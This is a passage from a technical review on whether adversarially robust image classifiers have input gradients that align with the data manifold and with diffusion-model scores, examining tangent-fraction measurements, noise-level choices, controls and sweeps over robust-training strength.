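Peng and colleagues measured the tangent fraction for standard face classifiers, taking most of the tangent spaces from GANs. At low resolution, they paired a VGG16 classifier with a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, both trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. At higher resolution, they paired a ResNet-18 with a StyleGAN, a later GAN that produces realistic portraits. The StyleGAN was trained on a different face dataset, FFHQ.

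They computed loss gradients at generated faces while a search adjusted each face to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen person. The tangent fractions stayed only slightly above chance, even as the confidence rose. Replacing the DCGAN with a GAN that takes the person's label as an extra input gave somewhat higher fractions.

A second measurement, on photographs, used tangent spaces from the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Peng and colleagues also used the same tangent spaces to train classifiers towards alignment. Before that training, the mean tangent fraction was about 0.15 for a VGG16 and 0.18 for FaceNet, a network designed for face recognition, compared with a chance level of 0.14.

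| Images | Source of tangent space | k | d | Chance level | Mean tangent fraction, standard networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reconstructed | Autoencoder | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Retina scans, reconstructed | Autoencoder | 6,272 | 150,528 | 0.20 | Above chance |
| Generated faces | DCGAN | 100 | 12,288 | 0.09 | Slightly above chance |
| Generated faces | StyleGAN | 512 | 150,528 | 0.06 | Slightly above chance |
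| Photographs of faces | Stable Diffusion autoencoder | 256 | 12,288 | 0.14 | 0.15 and 0.18 |

Such different models agree, so one poor autoencoder is unlikely to be responsible for the low values. Peng and colleagues also compared versions of a VGG16 saved at different points in training and found that alignment hardly changed as accuracy rose. This fits Bordt and colleagues' proof that accuracy does not guarantee alignment. None of these measurements on faces includes an adversarially trained network, so they provide a baseline for standard networks but do not test the effect of robust training.

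The generated faces may also be unlike any in the classifier's training set, because the search that produced them raises the classifier's confidence. Gradients at such faces may differ from those at real photographs. The Stable Diffusion measurement avoids this problem, and its result was similarly close to chance.

### The choice of k

In all these studies, k is the size of the code, which the generative model's designers chose. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder produces one number for every 48 pixel values, so k would be 256 for a 64 × 64 image and 1,024 for an image twice as wide and high, even if the larger image were only an enlarged copy of the smaller one. The chance level would remain 0.14. Bordt and colleagues' autoencoder for retina scans also has a fixed ratio, of one to 24.

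If k is larger than the true dimension of the manifold, the estimated tangent space contains extra directions, and both the measured fraction and the chance level rise. If k is too small, even a perfectly tangent gradient has a measured fraction below 1. For example, if a gradient is spread evenly over 400 true tangent directions and the autoencoder captures 144 of them, the measured fraction is √(144/400), or 0.6.

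The estimated tangent space can also have surplus directions when the decoder uses every code dimension but the data's codes do not fill the code space. On MNIST32, random codes fill all ten dimensions, so the images vary in every tangent direction. The codes of real photographs may occupy only a thin, curved part of the 144-dimensional code space. If so, the reconstructed photographs never vary in some of the decoder's 144 tangent directions at each point.

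Comparing two networks with the same tangent spaces removes part of this difficulty, because the chance level is the same for both. The difficulty remains when comparing fractions across datasets or generative models. It would be sensible to repeat a measurement with several values of k and check whether the gap between standard and robust networks persists after allowing for chance.

### Blur and curvature

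An autoencoder with a small code has to discard detail. Bordt and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 pictures as blurry in the instructions for their user study. The effect of the lost detail on the tangent fraction depends on which images the classifier was trained on.

A classifier trained on the original photographs can use fine texture, such as fur, that the autoencoder cannot reproduce. The part of its gradient that responds to this texture counts as perpendicular to the estimated manifold, even though real photographs vary in texture. Srinivas and colleagues' noise test and the face measurement with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder both have this weakness, although Peng and colleagues found the latter autoencoder's reconstructions visually close to the originals.

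Training on reconstructions avoids that mistake but changes the classifier. Reconstructions lack fine texture, so the classifier cannot learn to use it. They also lie exactly on a k-dimensional surface, without the small variations that real photographs have in every direction. Melamed and colleagues' analysis of flat manifolds suggests that training on such images does little to correct the random starting weights in the normal directions. Training on reconstructions could therefore give a higher or lower tangent fraction than training on photographs. Training the same network on each and measuring both classifiers against the same tangent spaces would show which.

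Curvature adds a further error because the tangent space at the reconstruction differs slightly from the one at the photograph. If the manifold bends like a circle of radius R, moving a distance s along it turns the tangent direction by s/R radians. Adding tangent noise of length s also moves a point about s²/(2R) off the manifold, so doubling the noise length quadruples that distance.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that larger noise requires an assumption about curvature, but expect image manifolds to be quite smooth. They cite work by Hang Shao and colleagues, who found low curvature in the manifolds that deep generative models produce. The manifolds of real images may bend much more sharply. For example, when a white line one pixel wide moves sideways across a black background, the tangent direction brightens the pixels on one side of the line and darkens those on the other. After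 the line has moved a few pixels, the tangent direction involves entirely different pixels, so it is perpendicular to the old one. Blurring the line makes the tangent direction change more gradually, so a model that blurs its images also has a flatter manifold.

### Low spatial frequencies

Blur also makes it easy to mistake smoothness for alignment, as on MNIST32. If an autoencoder produces mostly smooth images, its tangent directions will be mostly smooth, so any smooth gradient will have a high tangent fraction.

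There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. The best linear autoencoder for squared error keeps the k leading principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. In photographs, most of the variance lies in low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the image, so those components are smooth patterns. A nonlinear autoencoder can adapt its directions to each image, but training on pixel-by-pixel error still favors getting the large, smooth variations right first. A GAN's generator does not train on pixel-by-pixel error and can produce sharper images, so its tangent directions may suffer less from this bias.

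The effect could be as large as the differences under study. Suppose all 144 tangent directions for CIFAR-10 lay within the smoothest quarter of the possible patterns, 768 out of 3,072. A random mixture of those 768 patterns would be unrelated to the image, but it would have a tangent fraction of √(144/768), or 0.43. This is well above the standard gradient's 0.27 and as high as the value for Input × Gradient.

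Some published results are consistent with smoothness affecting the measured alignment. Bordt and colleagues found that SmoothGrad had the highest tangent fraction of the methods they compared on the enlarged letters, the X-rays and the retina scans. Peng and colleagues found that, with the same classifier, averaging the gradients of 50 altered copies of a face raised the alignment, whether they added noise to the copies or cropped, flipped and rotated them. As their algorithm is written, it takes each gradient with respect to the altered copy and averages the results pixel by pixel, without undoing the crop or flip. Averaging maps that don't line up blurs them, so some of the improvement may come from blurring alone.

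None of this shows that smoothness explains the effect of adversarial training, because a gradient that follows the manifold would also be smooth. The blurred and mismatched gradients proposed earlier as controls would help distinguish the two explanations. Estimated tangent spaces allow a third control, which replaces the tangent space at each image with a single space spanned by the leading k principal components of the whole dataset. If robust gradients lie just as much in this common space, the measurement has detected a preference for smooth patterns and gives no evidence about the local shape of the manifold. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (Bell, 2024) already uses principal components to compare standard and robust networks on MNIST.

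The noise test needs a control for spatial frequency. Normal noise spans almost all dimensions of pixel space and contains much more fine-grained variation than tangent noise of the same length, so a network that had only become insensitive to fine-grained variation would appear robust off the manifold. Testing with normal noise that has the same mix of spatial frequencies as the tangent noise would distinguish this insensitivity from actual off-manifold robustness.

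### Tangent directions from diffusion models

Diffusion models reproduce fine detail much better than small autoencoders, and they offer several ways to estimate a tangent space.

The first method uses the scores at noisy copies of an image, which Stanczuk and colleagues collected to count the manifold's dimensions. The singular vectors of these scores also separate the normal directions, which have large singular values, from the tangent ones. The method needs at least as many scores as there are normal directions, roughly 3,000 for a CIFAR-10 image.

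Another estimator uses the Jacobian of the denoiser, the function that predicts a clean image from a noisy one. For noise of variance σ², the denoiser's output is x + σ²∇log p_σ(x). Near the manifold, the leading term of the score is −(x − π(x))/σ², so the output is approximately π(x), the nearest point on the manifold. The derivative of π at a point on the manifold is the projector P. The denoiser's Jacobian should therefore have singular values near 1 for tangent directions and near 0 for normal ones.

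In *GeoEdit*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the tangent space at an image from a small set of generated images instead of derivatives. They make small random changes to the noise that produces the image and run the diffusion model from each altered version. They then subtract the original image from each result and take the main directions of the differences as the tangent space. On a parabola in the plane, this estimate was closer to the true tangent than the one from the denoiser's Jacobian.

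Zhang and colleagues also prove a three-term bound on the error. The first term grows with how far generated images can be from the manifold, the second with the curvature times the size σ of the changes to the starting noise, and the third with σ². All three are divided by a number that measures how strongly the changes move the image along the manifold. Smaller changes reduce the error from curvature, but not the error from generated images lying off the manifold.

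An ensemble has to contain more images than the tangent space has dimensions. Zhang and colleagues needed about 8 seconds for 10 altered versions of an image and 19 seconds for 20. These small ensembles were enough for editing pictures along a few directions. At that rate, a 144-dimensional tangent space would take more than two minutes per image, although a model for small images would be faster.

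Kim, Bordt, Srinivas, Peng and their colleagues all used autoencoders or GANs to measure classifier gradients. Zhang and colleagues' closest experiment to such a measurement used CLIP, a network that rates how well an image matches a description. They changed a portrait along the gradient of this rating, then used a few denoising steps to return it to the manifold. The portrait hardly changed when they used the raw gradient, but it changed to match the description when they first projected the gradient onto the tangent space. This suggests that most of the raw gradient was normal to the manifold, but they did not report a tangent fraction.

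Applying these estimators to classifiers would still require choosing a scale. If the data are Gaussian with variance v in some direction, the denoiser's Jacobian in that direction is v/(v + σ²), which is close to 1 when v is much larger than σ² and close to 0 when it is much smaller. Directions in which images vary by less than the noise therefore appear normal to the manifold, and in photographs these tend to be the finest details. The noise level plays the role of k, and a high level again favours smooth directions. Zhang and colleagues warn that at very low noise the denoiser mainly refines texture, and its Jacobian no longer has a few clearly dominant directions. Reporting the tangent fraction at several noise levels would show whether a robust gradient follows the manifold at fine scales or only at coarse ones.

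## Diffusion-model scores as the reference direction

A tangent space contains many directions unrelated to an image's class, whereas the score account specifies a single direction at each image. Diffusion models can estimate that direction without using the classifier. This approach requires choosing a noise level σ instead of k, and that choice can matter just as much.

### From a denoiser to a score

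A diffusion model's denoiser D learns to recover a clean image x from x + u, where u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Training penalises the squared difference between D(x + u, σ) and x. For a noisy image z, the best possible output is E[x|z], the average of all clean images that could have produced z, each weighted by its probability given z.

The density of noisy images, p_σ(z), is an average of Gaussians, one centred on each clean image x. Differentiating such a Gaussian with respect to z multiplies it by (x − z)/σ². Dividing the derivative of p_σ by p_σ then gives

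∇log p_σ(z) = E[x − z | z]/σ² = (D(z, σ) − z)/σ²

By Tweedie's formula, the score is therefore the step from the noisy image to the denoised one, divided by the noise variance. *PurSAMERE* (2026) instead uses this formula to move adversarial examples back towards probable images.

The formula gives the score of the blurred distribution, not of the data distribution. A small σ keeps the two close, but *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains that few noisy training samples then fall far from the data, so the network learns the score poorly there. Diffusion models address this by learning the score at many noise levels, so the user has to choose which level to use for the reference direction.

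The choice of noise level σ can reverse the score's direction. *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact score for a finite set of training images. It is a weighted average of the vectors from z to those images, divided by σ², with more weight on nearer images. Suppose the only two images are the numbers 0 and 1, and z is 0.4. With σ = 0.1, almost all the weight is on 0 and the score is about −40. With σ = 1, the weights are nearly equal, the denoised value is about 0.475 and the score is about +0.075.

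### What the noise level selects

The noise level σ also determines whether coarse or fine patterns dominate the score. For Gaussian data, the denoiser keeps a fraction v/(v + σ²) of an image's deviation from the mean in a direction with variance v. That deviation is typically about √v, so the score at a clean image has a component of about √v/(v + σ²) in that direction. For a given σ, this component is largest when v = σ².

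| Kind of pattern | Variance v | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Fine | 0.0025 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

At σ = 0.05, the finest detail dominates the score. The denoiser hardly changes the image at this level, and dividing by σ² multiplies any error in its output by 400, so the score estimate is also unreliable. At σ = 5, only coarse patterns remain. If σ² exceeds the data's variance in every direction, the denoiser returns roughly the average image for any input, and the score points from the photograph towards that average, so it looks like a photographic negative. A gradient that had turned towards or away from the image, as the margin account predicts, would also lie along this score, so a very high noise level cannot distinguish the two accounts.

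### The protocol of Srinivas and colleagues

Srinivas and colleagues say their study is, to their knowledge, the first to compare robust gradients quantitatively with independent estimates of the score. They estimated the score with EDM, a family of pretrained diffusion models from Tero Karras and colleagues.

1. For CIFAR-10, apply an EDM model trained without labels, with σ = 0.5. For ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images, apply a model that also takes the class label, with σ = 1.2.
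2. Subtract the input from the denoised image and divide by σ².
3. Compute the classifier's gradient from its logits.
4. Compare the gradient with the score using LPIPS.

They found that similarity rose with robustness strength up to a point and then declined.

For classifiers trained on full-size ImageNet photographs, the score was estimated on copies shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The gradient of such a classifier has more pixels than the score, so one of the two had to be resized before the comparison. The paper does not describe this step. Resizing could affect the result, because shrinking a gradient averages neighbouring pixels and makes it smoother.

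Srinivas and colleagues chose both noise levels before running the LPIPS comparison, picking the values that gave the score the best visual quality. This kept them from tuning σ to favour their hypothesis. But robust gradients are already known to look good to people, so some of the similarity could come from selecting a reference that also looks good. They report only one noise level per dataset, so readers cannot tell how much the result depends on it.

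The paper does not mention adding noise to the image before denoising it, and a rough calculation suggests that none was added. EDM models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on CIFAR-10. At a noisy image z = x + u, where u is the noise, the step D(z, σ) − z equals −u plus the denoiser's error. In each direction, the best denoiser's mean squared error is at most the smaller of σ² and the variance of the data. CIFAR-10 has 95% of its variance in 216 directions, which limits the typical length of the error to about 10. The score at a noisy image would therefore look mostly like static, so it is unlikely to have been chosen for its visual quality.

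Using a clean image causes a different problem. At σ = 0.5, nearly all the denoiser's training inputs were at a distance of 26 to 29 from their clean originals. A clean image is unlike any of them, so the network has to extrapolate, and the score estimate from Tweedie's formula is only as accurate as that extrapolation.

The clean input also affects what the score looks like. In the 2,856 weakest directions of CIFAR-10, the variance averages about 0.013 on EDM's pixel scale, far below σ² = 0.25. By the Gaussian formula, the denoiser would keep only about 5% of the detail in these directions. The score would be close to a blurred copy of the photograph minus the photograph, which shows its outlines with the contrast reversed. Any gradient that follows the same outlines could resemble the score under LPIPS.

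A simple control that needs no diffusion model is to subtract the original photograph from a blurred copy and compare the result with the gradient. If robust gradients resemble this difference image as much as they resemble the score, their resemblance to the score reflects edges and is no evidence that the classifier has learned a density.

### Three possible references

Diffusion models can supply three references, each with its own counterpart in the classifier. Let D(x) be the output of an unconditional denoiser and D(x, y) the output of one conditioned on the label y, both at noise level σ.

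| Reference | Estimate | Matching classifier gradient | Fixed by the predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional score | (D(x) − x)/σ² | Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ | No |
| Class-conditional score | (D(x, y) − x)/σ² | ∇f_y | No |
| Difference of the two | (D(x, y) − D(x))/σ² | ∇f_y − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ | Yes |

Ganz and colleagues derived the third from Bayes' rule and used it as a training target for the gradient of log p(y|x). *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) explains how classifier-free guidance, a standard way of steering image generators towards a class, relies on the same relation.

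The difference has two advantages as a reference. First, the classifier's predictions completely determine the matching gradient, so shifting all logits by the same amount does not affect it. Second, the image x cancels because the difference compares two denoised versions of the same input, so outlines that both denoisers remove do not appear in it. Any noise added to the input cancels in the same way.

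The denoised pictures with and without the class label, D(x, y) and D(x), can be very similar, which makes their difference unreliable. By Bayes' rule, D(x, y) − D(x) equals σ² times the posterior gradient. At low noise, this can easily be smaller than the errors of the two denoisers. Ganz and colleagues found that low noise levels gave meaningless pictures for this reason, while high ones gave pictures unrelated to the input image. They settled on intermediate levels, again judging by eye. They also used a single network for both scores, adding an eleventh label to CIFAR-10's ten to mean "no class given", so they didn't have to rescale the outputs of two separate models before subtracting them.

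#### A reference for noisy images

The difference of scores is the posterior gradient for noisy images, but classifiers normally process clean ones. Ganz and colleagues handled this mismatch by assuming that log p(y|x) is about the same for a clean image and its noisy version. The gradients can differ even where the values are close.

The earlier example of two thin Gaussian classes, with means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) and variances 0.1 and 0.001, shows by how much. Noise adds σ² to both variances, so the best classifier's gradient is proportional to

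(2/(0.1 + σ²), 0.2/(0.001 + σ²))

This is the same expression as for the penalised linear classifier, with σ² in place of the penalty weight λ. The cosine between this gradient and the gradient of the best classifier for clean data is 0.77 when σ² = 0.01 and 0.29 when σ² = 0.1.

A diffusion model therefore describes the best classifier for noisy images, and that classifier makes little use of directions in which the data hardly vary. Robust training can also make a network rely less on these directions, so a robust gradient could be closer to this reference than a standard gradient simply because the robust gradient and the reference both play down fine detail.

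Networks trained on noisy images allow a sharper test because cross-entropy trains them towards p(y|z) at the training noise level. At noisy inputs, their gradients should therefore match the difference of scores best when the diffusion model uses the same noise level σ. If the best match came at the same σ for every network, regardless of its training noise, the similarity would have some other source. Srinivas and colleagues kept σ fixed across networks, so their results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

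#### How accurate the estimates are

Chao and colleagues measured gradient and score errors on a dataset of two interlocking crescents in the plane, where the true scores can be calculated. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the average distance between its log-probability gradient and the true posterior gradient was 0.190 for one class and 0.181 for the other. A loss that penalises this distance reduced both figures to 0.052. Estimating the class-conditional score by adding the cross-entropy classifier's gradient to an unconditional score model gave errors of about 0.20, while using a separate score model for each class gave about 0.06.

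So training with cross-entropy can leave a classifier's gradients inaccurate even in two dimensions. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) reports a related result on handwritten digits. Two networks that differed only in their activation functions had almost the same accuracy (86.7% and 86.1%) and loss (0.4013 and 0.4018). The one with smoother activations had much smaller gradients and steered a diffusion model towards the intended digit better.

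The crescents also suggest that score models make a better reference than the gradients of an ordinary classifier, but a difference of two estimated scores is still inexact. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that such a difference is not in general the gradient of any classifier, because a network's output need not be the gradient of a function, in which case no classifier could match it perfectly at every image. Kwon and colleagues argue that the conditional and unconditional estimates in image generators can also be misaligned, so that following their difference leads off the manifold. In that case, part of the normal component that should cancel remains.

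### Adding up the logits

Srinivas and colleagues describe the sum of all ten logit gradients, which they compared with the unconditional score in their main CIFAR-10 experiment, as computing marginal probabilities. But to obtain the density of images from the joint density of images and labels, one has to add the densities exp fᵢ, not the logits. Adding the logits multiplies the densities:

Σᵢ fᵢ(x) = log Πᵢ exp fᵢ(x)

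The energy-based reading instead uses the probability-weighted sum Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) includes a temperature τ in this reading, so that log p(x) depends on log Σₖ exp(fₖ/τ). The gradient of this expression is also a weighted sum of logit gradients, and the weights become more equal as τ increases. The plain sum corresponds to infinite τ, whereas ordinary cross-entropy training uses τ = 1.

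In the earlier example of two classes along an axis, whether the weights matter at the point (0.5, 0.1) depends on the logits. If the logits are the true class log densities, half the plain sum is (−0.495, −10) and the weighted sum is (−0.04, −10). The cosine between them is 0.999 because the part common to both classes dominates. If the logits are instead ±0.99x₁, which give exactly the same predictions, the plain sum is zero and the weighted sum is (0.45, 0). Using the plain sum is therefore harmless in this example if the score account is true, but if the account is false, the plain sum may have no meaningful direction.

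Cross-entropy does not move the sum of the last layer's weights from its random initial value, while weight decay shrinks it. In practice, the summed gradient may therefore be a very small gradient of a random mixture of features. LPIPS would still be used to compare it with the score, because rescaling it for display makes it as visible as any other gradient.

Srinivas and colleagues also ran a class-conditional comparison on CIFAR-10 and found the same pattern, which shows that the pattern does not depend on the plain sum. Their ImageNet and ImageNet-64 experiments used the class-conditional comparison from the start.

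This resemblance is weaker evidence that the gradients approximate a score. The conditional and unconditional scores both contain the step from the photograph to a smoother version of it, so they can look much alike at moderate noise. The gradients of different logits may also look alike, because they all pass through the same earlier layers and may highlight the same edges. One could check this by measuring the gradient of a random mixture of features. If it resembles the score as closely as a class logit's gradient does, the resemblance comes from the robust features and has little to do with the class.

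Srinivas and colleagues write that they had no better stand-in than the score for the gradient of the best possible classifier. But they could have estimated that gradient from the two CIFAR-10 models they used, by subtracting the unconditional model's score estimate from the conditional model's. The errors would be less likely to cancel, though, because the models were trained separately.

### The missing cosines

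LPIPS cannot show whether a gradient and a score point in the same direction. The cosine between a robust classifier's gradient and an independent estimate of the score would show this, but no published study appears to report it.

The closest published cosines instead measure how steady a classifier's gradient is while it steers a diffusion model. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) trained two classifiers on synthetic 64 × 64 images of sports balls, one on clean images and one on images with a diffusion model's noise added. They used each classifier to steer the diffusion model and computed the cosine between the steering directions at successive steps. The cosine was high and fairly constant for the noise-trained classifier. For the classifier trained on clean images, it was close to zero for most of the process, as it would be for random directions, whose cosines have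 a standard deviation of 0.009 at this image size.

Classifier gradients can point in a consistent direction that is still wrong. Vaeth and colleagues smoothed a clean-trained classifier's gradients with Adam, an optimisation method that uses running averages. Successive directions became more similar, but the generated images did not improve. The classifier still classified only 15.63% of them as the intended ball, and the Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 126.5 to 127.5.

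A later study by the same group, *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025), uses photographs of faces. It divides the change in the gradient between neighbouring noise levels by the change in the image, and finds much lower values for the noise-trained classifier. This measure depends on the gradient's length as well as its direction, so a network with small gradients gets a low value even if they turn sharply. The measure does not compare gradients with a score either.

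*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports an alignment score that is at best slightly above chance. This score compares sets of main directions across many images, using enough directions to cover 90% of the variance in natural images. Those sets could overlap little even if the gradient followed the diffusion model's score at each photograph, so the result doesn't show whether it does.

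It would not be difficult to compute the cosine between the gradient of log p(y|x) and the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores at several noise levels. The mismatched-pair control proposed earlier would here pair the gradient at one image with the score difference at another image of the same class, to show how much of the cosine is specific to the image.

### Representations instead of gradients

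We can also compare classifiers with diffusion models by their *representations*, the lists of numbers a network computes on the way to its output. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compared an EDM diffusion model with robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Its similarity measure, CKNNA, is high when two networks place the same images close together. More robust classifiers tended to have representations more similar to the diffusion model's, although Huang and colleagues call the correlation weak.

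Better robust classifiers also tend to be more accurate on clean images, and any two good models might organise images in similar ways. To test whether accuracy alone was responsible, Huang and colleagues also plotted each classifier's similarity to a standard network from RobustBench, which should then rise in the same way. The comparison is a sensible but rough control because it does not hold clean accuracy fixed.

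A second alternative explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that a classifier could have become similar to the diffusion model by learning from its images rather than by becoming robust. As Huang and colleagues note, the better robust models often trained on large numbers of synthetic images, and researchers use EDM, the diffusion model in the comparison, to generate such images. Restricting the comparison to classifiers trained only on real photographs would remove this possibility.

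Huang and colleagues also tested the link by adding a term to the adversarial training loss that pulls the classifier's representation of each attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original image with a little noise added. For a wide ResNet trained with one million synthetic images, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 rose from 63.35% to 64.09%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.12% to 92.32%.

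The gain is small, but exposure to noise does not explain it. As a control, Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model's encoder to classify equally noisy images rather than denoise them. The resulting features were about as good for classification, yet using them as the target made the classifier less robust. The two targets also changed the input gradients differently. The diffusion features made them smaller, mostly at low spatial frequencies, while the classification features made them more sensitive to middle and high frequencies.

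These results suggest that denoising and robust classification favour some of the same features. However, the score account concerns gradients, and two networks can represent the same images as similar even when their gradients differ greatly.

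## Sweeps over the strength of robust training

In a sweep, researchers train many networks with different strengths of robust training and measure each one. The results can show whether alignment keeps rising with robustness and what else changes, whereas comparing one standard network with one robust network gives only two points on the curve.

### Three curves

Srinivas and colleagues ran the most complete sweep. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four robust objectives, each at many strengths: gradient-norm regularization with weight λ, training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, adversarial training with an ℓ₂ radius of ε, and a smoothness penalty of λ times the average of ‖f(x + u) − f(x)‖² over random noise u of a fixed size.

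For each network, they recorded its accuracy, its responses to tangent and normal noise of equal length, and the LPIPS similarity between its gradient and a diffusion model's score. Their main plots show the mean and range over ten random seeds.

Off-manifold sensitivity starts above on-manifold sensitivity and falls steadily as robust training gets stronger. On-manifold sensitivity stays roughly constant at first, then falls along with accuracy. Similarity to the score rises gradually, peaks at an intermediate strength and declines. The pattern is consistent across the objectives.

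The paper plots the peaks but does not give their positions as numbers. The positions would not be comparable across objectives anyway, because λ, σ and ε have different units. Plotting similarity against a shared quantity, such as clean accuracy, would show whether the peaks coincide.

Srinivas and colleagues found the same rise and decline in similarity for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-64, again with a loss of accuracy under the strongest training. For full-size ImageNet they used pretrained robust networks, and similarity only rose. The evidence for a decline therefore comes only from small images and networks deliberately made too robust.

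For small noise, the two sensitivity curves also determine the tangent fraction. Let r be the response to normal noise divided by the response to tangent noise. With k = 128 and d = 3,072, there are 23 normal directions for every tangent one, so

T ≈ 1 / √(1 + 23r²)

| r | Tangent fraction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 (chance) |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 |

The curves cross where the tangent fraction is at chance, so by this approximation the least robust networks have tangent fractions below chance. Bordt and colleagues found a standard CIFAR-10 network slightly above chance, but they trained it on reconstructions without fine texture, which could explain the discrepancy.

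### Three regimes

Srinivas and colleagues divide the sweep into three regimes.

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Similarity to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, slowly falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Below on-manifold sensitivity | Roughly constant | High | Near its peak |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply | Declining |

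The order of events supports the off-manifold account, because the networks first lost sensitivity in the normal directions, as Srinivas and colleagues had predicted. They had also predicted that on-manifold robustness would reduce accuracy, and the two curves fall together.

The measurements do not fully support the name "Bayes-aligned", because Srinivas and colleagues did not compare any network with the best possible classifier. In the earlier example of two thin Gaussian classes, the best classifier has a tangent fraction of only 0.10, and a penalty that makes the gradient more tangent also makes the classifier worse. So the network with the most tangent gradient in a sweep is not necessarily the closest to optimal.

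The off-manifold account does not by itself predict the decline in similarity. The tangent fraction depends only on the ratio r, so it stays the same if both sensitivities fall by the same factor. It declines only if on-manifold sensitivity falls by a larger factor than off-manifold sensitivity. Srinivas and colleagues report that both fall at high strength but do not report the ratio.

### Gradients at small radii

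Alignment appears even in networks trained to be only weakly robust. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 8/255. By eye, the gradients followed the image at every radius, while the standard network's gradient resembled a noisy version of the image. An attack with a radius of 32/255 could make a cat look like a dog or a truck look like a car on the adversarially trained networks, but only added noise on the standard network.

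| Training radius | CIFAR-10, clean images | CIFAR-10, attacks of radius 8/255 | Trained on SVHN, tested on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 90.88% | 0.00% | 53.98% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 4.53% | 75.99% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 14.41% | 75.73% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 27.30% | 77.26% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 47.37% | 69.25% |

The network trained at 1/255 lost no clean accuracy, but attacks of radius 8/255 succeeded on more than 95% of images. This fits the rising part of the similarity curve. It also shows that a network with readable gradients may offer little protection against ordinary attacks.

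The last column shows how well networks trained on house numbers recognised handwritten digits. The benefit of adversarial training was largest at 4/255 and smaller at 8/255. Aggarwal and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used bird classifiers to locate the bird in a photograph. The standard network placed an acceptable box around the bird in 60.37% of images, and adversarial training with radii of 0.5, 1 and 2 raised this to 77.93%, 74.55% and 69.93%. The test supplies the correct species, so wrong species predictions cannot directly explain the decline at larger radii. Neither task measures gradient alignment, so these results only suggest that alignment peaks at a similar strength.

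### Scores that keep rising

Pixel-removal tests gave different results. Kim and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 21 ℓ₂ radii from 0 to 0.8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They also used a fine grid of ℓ∞ radii, probably up to about 5/255 (the paper gives 0.4 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, which appears to be a misprint for 0.04). For each ranking of pixels, they altered 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and retrained three networks at each level.

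The ROAR and KAR scores both rose strongly with attack radius, except for the KAR score of the plain gradient in ℓ₂-trained networks. Clean accuracy fell almost steadily as the scores rose, and Kim and colleagues concluded that adversarial training trades accuracy for gradient interpretability. For a given loss of accuracy, ℓ₂ training scored better on ROAR and ℓ∞ training scored better on KAR. They linked this difference to how the gradients looked, which was smooth but less sparse after ℓ₂ training and very sparse but broken up after ℓ∞ training.

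Shah and colleagues found the same trend with DiffROAR. A larger training radius increased the score at every fraction of pixels kept on all four of their datasets.

These results are compatible with a peak in similarity to the score. Srinivas and colleagues strengthened robust training until accuracy collapsed. Kim and colleagues stopped at moderate radii, so their sweep may end before similarity starts to decline.

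The statistics also measure different things. Pixel-removal tests use only the order of the gradient's entries. Cubing every entry preserves that order, but if the entries are Gaussian, the cosine between the original and cubed gradients is only 0.77. Giving every entry a random sign would not normally affect DiffROAR either, but the gradient would no longer point towards the score. A gradient can therefore become better at locating informative pixels while resembling the score less.

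Remove-and-retrain tests evaluate new networks, so they also do not penalise the original one for losing accuracy. A poor classifier can score well if its gradient is large on the object. Part of the rise in ROAR may also come from smoothness, since ℓ₂ training smooths gradients and Song and colleagues found that blurring alone tends to raise the score.

### Comparisons of published robust networks

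Recent studies compare larger and more varied collections of networks, but they rank the networks by the robustness they achieved, not by training strength.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* covers 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, including some trained on generated images. The researchers started from random pixels and followed the gradient of log p(y|x) until the network was 90% confident in a class. They then measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled, using the participation ratio:

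(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

Here λⱼ is the variance of the images along their j-th main direction. The ratio is 1 if the images vary in only one direction and d if they vary equally in all d directions. It was about 3,060 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class.

Only the most robust networks produced recognisable animals, and only in the classes with the lowest dimensions. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced nothing recognisable, while one with 71% produced a horse, a dog and a deer. Aggarwal and colleagues obtained recognisable images from much less robust networks, but they started from photographs, which supply much of the images' structure.

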